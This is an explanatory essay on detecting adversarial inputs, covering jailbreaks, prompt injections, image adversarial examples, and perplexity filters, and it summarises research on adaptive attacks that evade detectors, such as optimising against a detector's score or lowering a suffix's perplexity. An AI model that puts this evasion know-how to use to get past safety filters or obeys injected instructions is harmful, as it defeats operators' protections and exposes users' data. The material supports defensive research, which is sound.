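# Structural versus intent-based detection of adversarial inputs to machine-learning systems

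## What an adversarial input is and what a detector can look at

An adversarial input is one that someone has chosen in order to make a machine-learning system behave in a way its operator or user does not want. It may be an image, a sound recording or a piece of text. Many operators defend their systems with a detector, a program that examines each input, and sometimes the system's response to it, and decides whether to raise an alarm. Designers can take two broad approaches. Structural detection looks for features that adversarial inputs share in their form, their statistics or their effect on the system. Intent-based detection estimates what the sender is trying to achieve.

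Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit the statistical nature of learned systems. The US standards agency NIST (2025) separates attacks that corrupt a model during training from attacks on a finished model in use in its taxonomy. Adversarial inputs belong to the second group.

### Adversarial examples, jailbreaks and prompt injections

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. For example, someone might shift the brightness of many pixels in a photograph of a teapot, by amounts too small to notice, so that a photo library that sorts pictures by subject files it under tortoises. The attacker calculates these changes, which may look like faint noise, often by working out how the classifier's output changes with the brightness of each pixel. Images are easier to attack this way than text because pixel values vary almost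 continuously, whereas replacing a word is a discrete change whose effect is difficult to predict.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. Suppose a developer trains a tutoring assistant to give hints but not answers. A pupil who gets an answer by asking for a short play in which a teacher reads out the answer sheet has jailbroken it. Developers worry about jailbreaks seeking help that could injure people.

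A prompt injection is an instruction planted in text that a model processes, such as an email or a web page, to divert the model from its user's task. For example, someone asks an assistant to summarise the morning's email. One message tells any AI that reads it to finish with a pancake recipe, and the assistant adds one to the end of its summary. NIST attributes the weakness to language models receiving instructions and data through the same channel, a flaw similar to the one behind decades-old attacks on databases. NIST uses the term more broadly to include users who try to override an application's instructions themselves, and it calls the planted kind "indirect" prompt injection.

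*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks from prompt injections by whose wishes the attack violates. In a jailbreak the user works against the model's designer, while in a prompt injection an outsider works against the user. The damage from a prompt injection tends to fall on particular people. Examples include a leaked file, a deleted folder or an email sent in someone's name.

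The word "adversarial" therefore refers to a purpose. NIST defines a jailbreak as an attack "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs", so an input sent without that intention is not a jailbreak. If a faulty camera sensor happened to produce the same pixel pattern on the teapot, the library would make the same mistake, but nobody would have attacked it. A detector can only infer purpose from the input and, where available, a record of the account that sent it and measurements of what the model does in response.

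### Structure, intent and content

Structural detection flags an input based on its form, statistics, relation to other inputs or effect on the model's computation, without judging the sender's purpose. Intent-based detection flags an input by inferring what its sender is trying to achieve. People often confuse both with content-based detection, which flags an input because its topic or wording is harmful. For example, a content-based filter might block every mention of nerve agents, regardless of why the sender raised the subject or how the prompt is built.

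Structural, content-based and intent-based detectors can give different results on the same prompt. For example, the organiser of an office security course asks an assistant to translate a quoted sentence into French for a slide. The sentence is an instruction to any AI assistant that reads it to drop its task and write a poem about turnips. A structural detector that searches for commands to the machine inside quoted material will flag the prompt. A content-based detector should not flag it, since a poem about turnips is harmless. A well-functioning intent-based detector will also let it through, because the sender wants a translation.

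The same sentence could also appear in a stranger's email that the assistant is summarising for somebody else. The structural and content-based verdicts would stay the same, but the intent-based one should reverse, because the writer of the email is trying to divert the assistant. If the sentence asked for a poison recipe instead of the poem, the content-based detector would flag it in both settings, even though the course organiser is still innocent. The model's behaviour also matters. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), a study of prompt-injection detectors, does not count an attack as successful when the model merely quotes, translates or warns about the planted instruction.

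The wording of a detector's task can reintroduce intent. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026), an empirical study of security and privacy, sets out separate yes-or-no questions for prompt injection, jailbreaks and harmful content. The injection question is whether a text contains instructions that attempt to override or redirect the original task, and the jailbreak question is whether an input attempts to bypass safeguards. "Attempt" refers to purpose, although a program may answer either question from surface features alone. The harmful-content question is whether a text gives substantive help towards harmful behaviour, with no reference to purpose. A text that discusses a harmful topic without enabling such behaviour counts as benign.

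A detector's name is not enough to tell whether it is structural or intent-based. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) builds what it calls a structural score from hand-written rules. Most of the rules concern form: attempts to cancel earlier instructions, text disguised as a system message, and encoded passages. But one rule adds points for words related to malware, weapons and other dangerous subjects, so the score is partly content-based. Detectors that learn from examples are even harder to classify, because nobody wrote down what they should respond to. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) found that some of these respond mainly to harmful content, although their makers offer them as injection detectors. A detector may also make no judgement of intent when it runs, yet be trained on examples that people labelled "attack" or "harmless" almost entirely by judging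 intent.

### What a structural detector can read

The most obvious evidence is the input itself. A program can measure how improbable a language model finds a text (its perplexity), compare an image's statistics with those of ordinary photographs, or search a document for sentences that address the machine. These checks can run before the main model does, which avoids processing a prompt that the operator will block anyway. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of defences against jailbreaks, sorts detectors by how much text they examine: single words or word fragments, a whole prompt or response, or an entire conversation.

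A detector can also look at earlier inputs. An attacker searching for an input that works may send hundreds of near-copies, each unremarkable on its own. Query-history detection, which research papers usually call stateful detection, compares each new query with stored ones and flags close matches. It requires the operator to keep records of past queries and search them quickly.

A detector can also read the model's activations, the intermediate numbers a neural network computes while processing an input, which may show a pattern during an attack. Customers who reach a model only through a company's interface cannot read its activations, but, as *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* points out, anyone who runs an open-weight model (one whose parameters are available to download) can. A detector can inspect the finished answer too, but checking whether the answer is harmful is a content-based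 check.

A defender has good reasons to prefer this sort of evidence to a judgement of intent. A twenty-word prompt may give almost no indication of intent. Intent is also easy to fake. An attacker can easily add a phrase like "for my slides" to the translation request, and attackers will learn to use such phrases if a detector gives weight to them. The right answer may also depend on who is asking. A nurse and a poisoner could use identical words to send a dual-use request, such as a question about the lethal dose of a common medicine.

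A detector that relies on structure can flag harmless inputs, because many unusual inputs are innocent, such as bad scans, pasted computer code, rare languages and lists of part numbers. Harmless text can also closely resemble an attack. Akinrele and Gowda describe detectors that flag ordinary prompts for containing words such as "ignore" or "system", and they test on NotInject, a collection of harmless prompts that other researchers assembled to provoke this mistake. Structural detectors can also miss harmful inputs, since a person who asks for dangerous help in plain, grammatical English may leave no structural trace.

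A structural detector is more reliable when it looks for a trace that the attack needs, provided it can distinguish that trace from similar features in harmless inputs. Some traces are by-products of the tool that made the input, and a better tool would leave them out. Others are harder to remove because the attack depends on them. For example, a prompt injection has to influence the model, so one that contained nothing the model would treat as an instruction would probably fail.

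### Thresholds and the base rate

Most detectors give each input a score and flag it if the score exceeds a threshold chosen by the operator. The threshold determines the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless inputs that the detector flags, and the false-negative rate, which is the share of hostile inputs that it lets through. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but disturbs more innocent users. A low false-negative rate alone does not make a detector useful, since flagging every input would reduce that rate to zero.

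Researchers often summarise performance over all thresholds with a single number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen hostile input higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUROC is convenient for comparing detectors, but it gives equal weight to thresholds that no operator would use. For example, Akinrele and Gowda report that a simple classifier based on word frequencies reached an AUROC of 0.92 on a test of 339 injections and 339 harmless prompts with suspicious wording. It caught 23% of the injections when the threshold was set to flag 1% of the harmless prompts, 54% at 5%, and 75% at 10%. The 23% figure is rough because 1% of 339 prompts is only about three.

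A false-positive rate of 1% can be too high, because attacks are usually rare. If a service receives 1,000,000 prompts, of which 100 are hostile, a detector that catches 90% of hostile prompts with a false-positive rate of 1% will flag 90 hostile prompts and about 10,000 harmless ones.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile prompts | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless prompts | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
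| All prompts | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,089 alarms, 90 are right, which is 0.9%. Bayes' theorem gives the general rule:

P(hostile | alarm) = (h × d) / (h × d + (1 − h) × f)

Here h is the share of inputs that are hostile, d is the share of hostile inputs that the detector catches, and f is the false-positive rate. When h is tiny, the result depends mostly on f. Even if the detector caught all 100 hostile prompts at the same false-positive rate, only about 1% of its alarms would be correct. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01%, with detection left at 90%, would raise that share to about 47%.

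Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about programs that monitor computer networks for break-ins. His first example is a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has roughly a 1% chance of being ill. His second is a small installation that produces 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. If a detector caught every intrusion and raised one false alarm per 100,000 harmless records, two thirds of its alarms would be genuine. With one false alarm per 1,000, only about 2% would be genuine, and Axelsson expected the person on duty to have stopped paying attention by then. He assumed the intrusion rate rather than measuring it, but the conclusion holds even if the rate changes substantially.

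A few hundred harmless prompts are too few to establish a false-positive rate of one in 100,000, and many published tests are about that size. An operator who sends flagged prompts to a slower, more careful check can tolerate many more false alarms than one who suspends the account.

### What the attacker knows

These error rates describe a detector's performance on a particular collection of inputs, but an attacker can send different ones. How well the attacker can choose them depends on access. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the model's parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker can do little more than send inputs and observe the outputs. NIST calls the wide range between them grey-box. Nasr and colleagues further divide black-box access according to whether the attacker receives the model's numerical scores or only its final output.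 An attacker may also know the model but not the detector, or the reverse. Keeping a model secret does not fully protect it, because some attacks developed on an open-weight model also work on closed ones.

An adaptive attacker knows or probes the defence and optimises attacks against it. A static test runs the defence on a fixed set of known attacks that were not designed for it. Computer security researchers have long assumed that the attacker knows the design, so that a defence can't pass a test merely because the attacker is ignorant of it. Nasr and colleagues found that researchers working on language-model defences had largely stopped making this assumption. They took 12 published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero, and attacked them with gradient methods, reinforcement learning, automated search and a competition among more than 500 people. They reached success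 rates above 90% against most of the 12.

Two of those defences are meant to keep the model focused on the user's request. Spotlighting marks the untrusted text, for instance with special symbols, so that the model can distinguish it from instructions, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the request after the untrusted text. A benchmark's own static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but an automated search that adapted to each defence succeeded more than 95% of the time. Nasr and colleagues allowed themselves a great deal of computing power and chose whichever attack seemed most likely to work on each defence, so their results show that someone can break these defences, but not how often anyone would in ordinary use.

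A detector that can be fooled may still make an attack harder. Wang and colleagues define a successful jailbreak, where a detector is present, as one in which the detector allows the exchange and the model produces the harmful answer. If the changes that get a prompt past the detector also make the model less likely to produce that answer, the attacker has a harder time meeting both conditions.

### Spam filters and intrusion detection

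Spam filters faced adaptive attackers long before language models did. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) modeled spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. The filter weighted each word by how much more common it was in spam than in legitimate mail, and flagged a message if its total weight passed a threshold. The spammer could lower the total by adding words typical of legitimate mail, losing one unit for each added word and gaining 20 for each message that got through. On a collection with 481 spam messages, the filter missed 94 before the spammer added words and all 481 afterward. A filter that allowed for the disguise missed 93 and flagged no legitimate mail, but this result assumes the spammer believes the old filter is still in place. When Dalvi and colleagues let both sides keep adapting, the filter's performance rose and fell as the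 spammer's added words became less useful and then useful again. The model also assumed that the spammer had perfect knowledge of the original filter. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called that assumption unrealistic and showed how an attacker could learn enough about a simple filter to get past it.

Intrusion detection is the closer parallel to structural detection, because many intrusion detection systems flag any departure from normal activity. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why working networks rarely used machine-learning systems of this type, even though researchers had published many. Part of their answer was that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its training examples than at finding meaningful novelties. Normal network traffic also varies so much that odd events are common, and each false alarm takes up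 an analyst's time. They used the term "semantic gap" for the difference between knowing that activity is abnormal and knowing whether it is an attack.

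## Statistical tests for altered images

Altered images are the simplest case for structural detection because they carry no message. When a photo library files an altered photograph of a teapot under tortoises, the photograph still shows a teapot, and the changed pixels contain no request or reason for a detector to judge. The detector can only look for a statistical trace of the alteration. Such a trace is stronger evidence of an attack than an anomaly in network traffic is, because few innocent processes change pixels in the precise way an attack does. The main difficulty is finding a trace that the attacker can't remove.

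### How the tests work

The most direct method is to train a second neural network to tell altered images from originals. The developer makes an altered copy of each training image by running an attack on the original classifier. Some developers instead add a class to the original classifier, so that a program that recognises ten digits has an eleventh label for altered images. Others use the values that the original classifier computes in its inner layers as input to the second network. Developers don't specify which features these detectors should use, so the detectors may learn features that only one attack program produces.

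Principal component analysis represents each image in a collection as a weighted sum of patterns, called components, ordered from those that account for the most variation across the collection to those that account for the least. The last components account for almost none of the differences between ordinary images, but an attack may put noticeable weight on them. A detector calculates the weights for each new image and flags the image if the last ones are unusually large. The analysis also works on the values in a network's inner layers.

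Distribution tests check whether images come from the same source as ordinary ones. One of them, maximum mean discrepancy, measures how far apart two batches of images are. The test then shuffles the images between the batches many times and measures the distance again after each shuffle. If the original distance is larger than almost all the shuffled ones, the batches probably come from different sources. Kernel density estimation, unlike this test, can judge a single image. It compares the image's values in the classifier's last hidden layer with those of training images that have the label the classifier assigned to it. An image labelled "tortoise" whose values are far from those of known tortoises gets a low score and triggers an alarm.

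Stability tests disturb the image or the classifier and check whether the prediction changes. They rely on the idea that an adversarial example depends on a precise pattern of changes, which a small disturbance may break. A simple version blurs the image by replacing each pixel with the average of a three-by-three block. A more elaborate version uses dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. The program classifies the image about 30 times with different parts switched off, adds up the variances of the class probabilities, and flags the image if the total is too high.

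### Ten detectors and three attackers

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten such detectors, which other researchers had proposed in seven papers within about a year. The tests used two standard collections of small images: MNIST, which has 70,000 greyscale handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, and CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 colour pictures of ten kinds of object, each 32 by 32 pixels.

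A detector can be tested against attackers with three levels of knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker does not know the detector exists, so this case amounts to a static test. A perfect-knowledge attacker has white-box access to both the classifier and the detector. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the detector's design and training method but does not have the trained detector or its exact training data.

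Carlini and Wagner also measured how much each detector raised the distortion, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. A large enough rise would make the alteration visible to a person. The table gives the results for one detector from each family.

| Detector | Zero-knowledge attacker | Perfect-knowledge attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Extra class for altered images | Caught 98.5% on MNIST; on CIFAR-10, catching 70% meant flagging 40% of ordinary images | Always succeeded on MNIST, with 10% more distortion |
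| Weight on the last principal components | Worked on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10 | Succeeded by leaving the last components unchanged |
| Kernel density estimation | Worked on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10 | Succeeded on MNIST, with distortion rising from 2.05 to 3.81 |
| Dropout | Caught 75% on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 | Succeeded 98% of the time; distortion rose from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST and about fivefold on CIFAR-10 |

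The principal-component detector worked on MNIST because the attack happened to change the border pixels. MNIST digits are centered, so these pixels are almost always zero, and the last principal components consist mostly of them. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between altered and ordinary images.

Kernel density estimation failed on CIFAR-10 because, in 80% of cases, the altered image looked more typical of its wrong class than the original did of its correct one. Maximum mean discrepancy failed too, even with a batch of 10,000 altered CIFAR-10 images.

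Some of the original results depended on weak attacks. One detector that uses a network's inner layers caught 99% of the examples made with two older methods. When Carlini and Wagner used their own stronger attack, the best version of the detector they could train caught 81% of the examples and flagged 28% of ordinary images, even though the attack still wasn't designed to evade it.

Hiding the detector's parameters helped little. To simulate an attacker with limited knowledge, Carlini and Wagner split the training data in half, trained one model on each half, and attacked the second model with access only to the first. Against models with the extra class, the attack succeeded 98% of the time, the same as against unprotected models, and needed only 4% more distortion. Against the dropout defense on MNIST, 90% of the examples that worked on the first model also fooled the second, and 15% more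 distortion raised that to 98%.

Of the ten detectors, five gave no protection against a perfect-knowledge attacker, three gave slight protection, and two helped only on simple images.

### Why one search can defeat both

The attack is a search for an altered image x′ that is close to the original x. It minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′)

The first term is the squared distortion. The second, ℓ, is a penalty that falls as the classifier's output moves towards the label the attacker wants, and c sets the balance between the two terms. At each step, the program shifts all the pixels slightly in the direction that lowers the total.

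An attacker who also wants to evade a detector adds a penalty that falls as the detector's score moves towards "ordinary". The same procedure still works because the score depends on the same pixels and usually changes smoothly with them. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 adjustable numbers, three colour values per pixel, and the attacker only has to fool the classifier and evade the detector. The detector rules out some of the changes that would fool the classifier, but many others normally remain. Blurring requires no second penalty because averaging neighbouring pixels is equivalent to adding a layer to the front of the network. Carlini and Wagner attacked this longer network in the usual way and needed no extra distortion.

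The penalty needs careful design. For detectors that use a separate second network, Carlini and Wagner combined the detector and the classifier into a single function with an alarm class, whose score is

(D + 1) × M

where D is the detector's score, positive for "altered", and M is the highest score among the ordinary classes. If M is 10 and D is 0.2, the alarm class scores 12 and wins. If D is −0.2, it scores 8 and loses. An image to which the combined function gives the attacker's label has therefore fooled both networks.

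The same approach failed against dropout, which still caught 60% of the examples, because the dropout score varied so widely that no single value of c worked. Carlini and Wagner then took several fixed copies of the network, each with different parts switched off, and searched for an image that all of them would mislabel in the same way. Such an image causes little disagreement between runs, and this attack succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attempt, dropout would have looked much stronger than it was. Any detector that has survived only its designers' own adaptive attack may also be weaker than it looks.

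Carlini and Wagner concluded that there were "no known intrinsic properties" separating adversarial examples from ordinary images. The traces that earlier researchers had found came from the dataset or the attack program, and a different attack could avoid them. The failure of ten detectors does not prove that no such property exists. Carlini and Wagner considered randomisation, as in dropout, the most promising direction because it had greatly increased the distortion an attack needed.

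### Adaptive testing in 2026

Carlini and Wagner urged anyone proposing a detector to attack it with full knowledge of its design and to report its false-positive rate. Several recent papers do so. The final evaluation in *GraphRectify* (2026), a paper on moving a detector from one network to another, uses attacks that target the classifier and detector together. *Learning to Verify* (2026) compares several detectors by attacking each through its own anomaly score, with the threshold set to flag 5% of clean images. Its proposed detector did best, catching a substantial portion of the successful attacks.

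A detector that performs well on unfamiliar attacks still needs an adaptive test. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a detector trained on one attack also recognised examples from four others. That test is static, but the paper includes a separate adaptive one. *Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Robotic Perception* (Sharawy, Nakshbandi and Grigorescu, 2026) tests much less. It reports results only for the fast gradient sign method, a quick and weak attack that Carlini and Wagner had warned against relying on.

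An adaptive test can also mislead if the false-positive rate is wrong. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) concerns images altered so heavily that they can look like pure noise, although the classifier keeps the original label. One detector measures how far an image's features lie from normal, and its threshold was set on the same images used to build it. It seemed to catch every adaptive attack, but it also flagged 77% of harmless new images. When thresholds were set on new data, no detector of this type withstood an attacker who knew which one was in use.

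### Two measures that must agree

Some designers try to prove that evasion is impossible under stated conditions. One example is *KoALA* (Li and Shoukry, 2025), whose detector turns each image into a list of numbers, called features, and stores a typical list, called a prototype, for each class. An attacker who can make only limited changes can alter either many features slightly or a few features a lot. The detector therefore finds the nearest prototype in two ways. One uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is sensitive to small shifts across many features. The other counts the features that differ from the prototype by more than a set fraction of the average difference. If the two methods choose different classes, the detector raises an alarm.

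Their theorem gives conditions under which no attack can lead both methods to the same wrong class:

- The features are positive and add up to 1.
- The attack's total effect on the features stays within a known budget.
- No single feature changes by more than 3/16 of its original value.
- Both methods classify the original image correctly.
- The prototypes of the true class and the wrong class are far enough apart in at least one feature.

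The proof shows that changing the count uses so much of the budget that too little is left to change the divergence. It also shows that a suitable counting threshold exists for the image in question, but the detector in the main CIFAR-10 tests used one fixed threshold.

In a test that allowed each pixel to change by up to 2 of 255 brightness levels, 3,345 of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images met the conditions, and the detector handled all of them correctly. It missed 965 of the other 1,655. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset, only 510 of 5,000 images met the conditions. Li and Shoukry count an attack as detected if the image is flagged or still labeled correctly, so these figures include attacks that would have failed anyway.

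The guarantee is also difficult to use in practice. Its conditions refer to the original image, which the operator never sees, so the operator cannot tell whether an incoming image is covered. The detection rates come from standard attacks, none of which Li and Shoukry describe as aimed at the agreement test. An adaptive attacker would search for an image that both methods assign to the same wrong class, and the theorem does not rule this out for images outside its conditions.

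### A guarantee based on the classifier's margin

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves a guarantee that covers every attack, including adaptive ones, up to a chosen distortion ε. Florian Tramèr had already proved that detecting adversarial examples is nearly as hard as classifying them correctly, but the construction in his proof requires too much computation to deploy.

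The guarantee depends on the classifier's margin and its Lipschitz constant, L. The margin is the gap between the highest and second-highest class scores. L limits how much the classifier's output can change for each unit of change in the image.

Suppose an attack turns a "teapot" with margin m into a "tortoise" with margin m′. The teapot score starts at least m above the tortoise score and ends at least m′ below it, so the difference between the two scores changes by at least m + m′. The Lipschitz constant limits that change, which gives

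m + m′ ≤ √2 · L · ε

The √2 appears because two scores move at once. The defender can't observe m, but m can't be negative, so m′ is at most √2 · L · ε. A detector that flags every image with a margin up to that value catches every successful attack within the distortion limit, however the attacker found it. For example, if L is 1 and ε is 0.5, the detector flags every image with a margin of about 0.71 or less.

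The drawback is that many ordinary images also have small margins. Zhang and colleagues tested the fully guaranteed detector on CIFAR-10, using a network built so that L is 1. It flagged 10.5% of ordinary images at ε = 0.1, 31.5% at 0.3, 58.5% at 0.5 and 95% at 1.0. Carlini and Wagner found that a distortion of 1.1 was still imperceptible on CIFAR-10 images, so a detector guaranteed to catch such changes would flag nearly all ordinary images.

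For most existing networks, nobody knows a useful value of L. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimate it separately for each image by altering the image slightly and measuring how the margin changes. On a standard CIFAR-10 network at ε = 0.1, the better of their two methods on large networks caught every attack in the main test and flagged about 30% of ordinary images. The proof covered only the 75% of attacks for which the estimate of L was high enough. At ε = 0.5, the method flagged 93.6% of ordinary images. Training the classifier on attacked images, which widens its margins, reduced this to 32.2%.

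Zhang and colleagues also tested the estimated versions against an adaptive attacker who looked for the wrong label with the largest possible margin. No attacks evaded them on CIFAR-10, and at most 2.8% did on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. This attacker did not try to lower the detector's estimate of L, and an attacker who did might succeed more often.

The main guarantee assumes a limit on the total distortion of the image. When Zhang and colleagues instead limited the change in each pixel to 1.5 of 255 brightness levels, the detector caught 99.5% of attacks but also flagged 80% of ordinary images.

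### A trade-off between evasion and effect

An attacker who only wants a wrong label can often keep the image's other statistics normal. Evasion may be harder when the detector measures what the attacker wants to damage. Some robots use a world model, a neural network that predicts a short stretch of the future from the current camera image. A planner may use that prediction to choose the robot's actions. In *Attacking the Trusted Imagination*, Chen, Ji and Guo (2026) altered camera images to spoil the predictions and built a detector that examines the prediction instead of the image.

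The world model generates its predictions by removing noise in steps. The detector takes a finished prediction and measures how large a correction the model would still make to it. This correction is small for natural predictions and usually larger for corrupted ones. Against attackers who did not try to evade it, the detector had an AUROC of 0.89 for the smallest alterations tested and 1.00 for larger ones.

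Chen and colleagues then gave the attacker a second goal of keeping the detector score low, and varied the weight of that goal. They measured corruption as one minus the cosine similarity between the predictions with and without the attack, so zero means the attack had no effect.

| Weight on evasion | Corruption | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.279 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.241 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.156 | 0.31 |
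| 8 | 0.064 | 0.06 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the defence holds, because an attacker can evade the detector only by giving up the corruption, but their figures support a weaker claim. With a weight of 2, the detector performed worse than chance while 56% of the corruption remained, and they did not test whether that much corruption would mislead a planner.

An AUROC far below 0.5 also means that the attacked predictions looked more natural than the clean ones. A detector that flagged both unusually low and unusually high scores might catch them, although the attacker could respond by aiming for an average score. The adaptive test covered only four simulated tasks, and Chen and colleagues do not rule out that a better search could preserve more of the damage.

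## Perplexity filters for machine-optimised prompts

Text gives an attacker less room for fine adjustment than an image does, and for a while this made machine-written jailbreaks easy to catch. In 2023 Zou and colleagues published GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), a program that finds jailbreaks automatically. It searches for a short suffix that, when added to a request the model would normally refuse, makes the model most likely to comply. The search ignores readability, and very few combinations of tokens (words or fragments of words) form sentences, so the суffix it finds is usually a jumble of fragments, punctuation and scraps of code.

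People rarely write text that looks like a machine-optimised prompt, so a defender could catch these prompts without working out what the request was about or what the sender wanted.

### How the filter works

A language model reads text from left to right and gives every possible next token a probability. After "The kettle is on the", it might give "stove" a probability of 0.3 and "parliament" one of 0.000001. Perplexity summarises these probabilities over a whole text. For a text of n tokens it is

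perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

where p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) is the probability of token i given all the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of 0.1, the perplexity would be 10, as though the model had to guess among ten equally likely tokens at each step.

The simplest filter calculates the perplexity of the whole prompt and flags the prompt if the result is above a threshold. Because perplexity averages over all tokens, ordinary text can hide a short, improbable suffix. Suppose a prompt has 30 ordinary tokens, each with a probability of 0.1, followed by 20 suffix tokens, each with a probability of 0.0001. The average negative base-10 log probability is (30 × 1 + 20 × 4) / 50 = 2.2, so the prompt's perplexity is 10^2.2, or about 158. The suffix alone has a perplexity of 10,000. A filter with a threshold of 1,000 would therefore pass the whole prompt but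 flag the suffix if it scored the suffix separately.

A windowed filter splits the prompt into short stretches and flags it if the perplexity of any stretch exceeds the threshold. With ten-token windows, the example prompt produces three scores of 10 and two of 10,000. A long window mixes the suffix with ordinary text, while with a very short one, a single odd word may trigger the filter. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* describes a detector that works on individual tokens and takes their context into account.

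The model that measures perplexity need not be the one under attack. In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) used GPT-2, a small open-weight model. Prompts with adversarial suffixes had extremely high perplexity, and nearly 90% of the GCG strings they measured scored above 1,000. When they tested many kinds of ordinary prompt, a plain threshold raised too many false alarms, so they trained a classifier on both prompt length and perplexity.

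### The first adaptive test

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested both kinds of filter against GCG on five small chatbots. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any prompt in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, which guaranteed that every request in the collection would pass the filter if it had no suffix. The filter did not screen for plainly worded harmful requests, so the chatbot had to refuse those on its own.

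The whole-prompt filter let through at most 1% of unmodified GCG prompts on any model, and the windowed filter, with ten-token windows, let through none. Without a filter, the same attack had succeeded 79% of the time on the chatbot Vicuna and 96% of the time on the chatbot Guanaco.

Jain and colleagues then simulated an attacker who knew about the filter by adding low perplexity to the attack's objective. At one setting, the new prompts almost always passed the whole-prompt filter, and about 20% passed the windowed one. But harmful requests with the new suffixes succeeded only about as often as the same requests with no suffix. Giving more weight to low perplexity weakened the attack further.

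Other variants of the attack did better. The best had an average success rate of 52%, and 32% of its prompts passed a ten-token windowed filter. The share of prompts that both passed the filter and worked was therefore at most 32% and may have been much lower.

This result was very different from the results with images, where Carlini and Wagner's attacker could usually fool a classifier and a detector at once. The text attacker could change only about 20 tokens, and replacing any of them could abruptly change both the perplexity and the model's response. Jain and colleagues attributed the filter's success to the weakness of the programs then available for searching over text, and warned that better programs could make language models as hard to defend as image classifiers.

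### Harmless text with high perplexity

The filters also flagged many innocent prompts. Jain and colleagues ran them on AlpacaEval, a collection of ordinary instructions. The whole-prompt filter flagged an average of 6.3% of the instructions across the five chatbots, and the windowed filter flagged 8.9%. The windowed figure ranged from 2.5% to 16% depending on the model used to measure perplexity. They considered it untenable to refuse so many prompts, and suggested sending flagged prompts to other defences instead.

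Part of the trouble was the threshold, which came from a set of harmful requests and had no connection to an acceptable false-positive rate. But perplexity also responds to things that have nothing to do with an attack. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives the GPT-2 perplexities of three short sentences:

| Sentence | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| This film is good | 137 |
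| This film is bad | 237 |
| This film is goodd | 1,045 |

Reversing the meaning of the sentence less than doubled its perplexity, whereas one typing error multiplied it by more than seven. The misspelt sentence would exceed a threshold of 1,000. Very short texts are especially prone to such jumps because one improbable token has a large effect on the average. Windowed filters extend this problem to long prompts because they score them as a series of very short texts.

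### Readable attacks

This kind of filter has little to detect when an attack produces readable text. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of the filter at Google DeepMind on prompt injections rather than jailbreaks. In the initial experiments, on early versions of Gemini 1.5, a user asked an assistant to summarise an email that contained an instruction to send the user's passport number to the attacker. All the private data was fictional. The filter examined only the retrieved email.

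Three automated programs generated the injections. Beam Search produced suffixes that no person could interpret, while Actor Critic and TAP produced natural language. Shi and colleagues set the filter's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless emails.

| Program | Type of text | Caught on Gemini 1.5 Flash | Caught on Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Search | Unreadable | 75% | 69% |
| Actor Critic | Readable | 0% | 0% |
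| TAP | Readable | 0% | 0% |

With a 20-token window, the best length Shi and colleagues tried, the filter caught 81% of the type of attack it was designed for, with no false alarms. It failed completely on the other two programs, which matters more to a defender because an attacker can choose which program to use.

The harmless emails in this test were all spam, so the 1% rate may not hold for other material. Shi and colleagues warned that computer code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity and might cause many false alarms, but they did not measure how many. A working inbox contains plenty of all three. Shi and colleagues also doubted that any single threshold and window length would suit every topic.

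The later Gemini 2.0 tests, which used calendar entries instead of emails, included static and adaptive attacks. The best static injection, written without regard to the filter, still succeeded more than 90% of the time. Shi and colleagues then ran the three programs directly against the filtered model. Actor Critic's best injection succeeded 75% of the time, Beam Search's 68% and TAP's 62%.

In principle, an adaptive attack should do at least as well as a static one, but Shi and colleagues suspect that defences sometimes give the search programs a noisier signal, so the programs find worse injections even though better ones exist. An attacker can still use the static injection, so the higher figure is the better guide to the danger. The filter had previously succeeded only against Beam Search, but when that program searched with the filter in place, it found an injection that usually passed.

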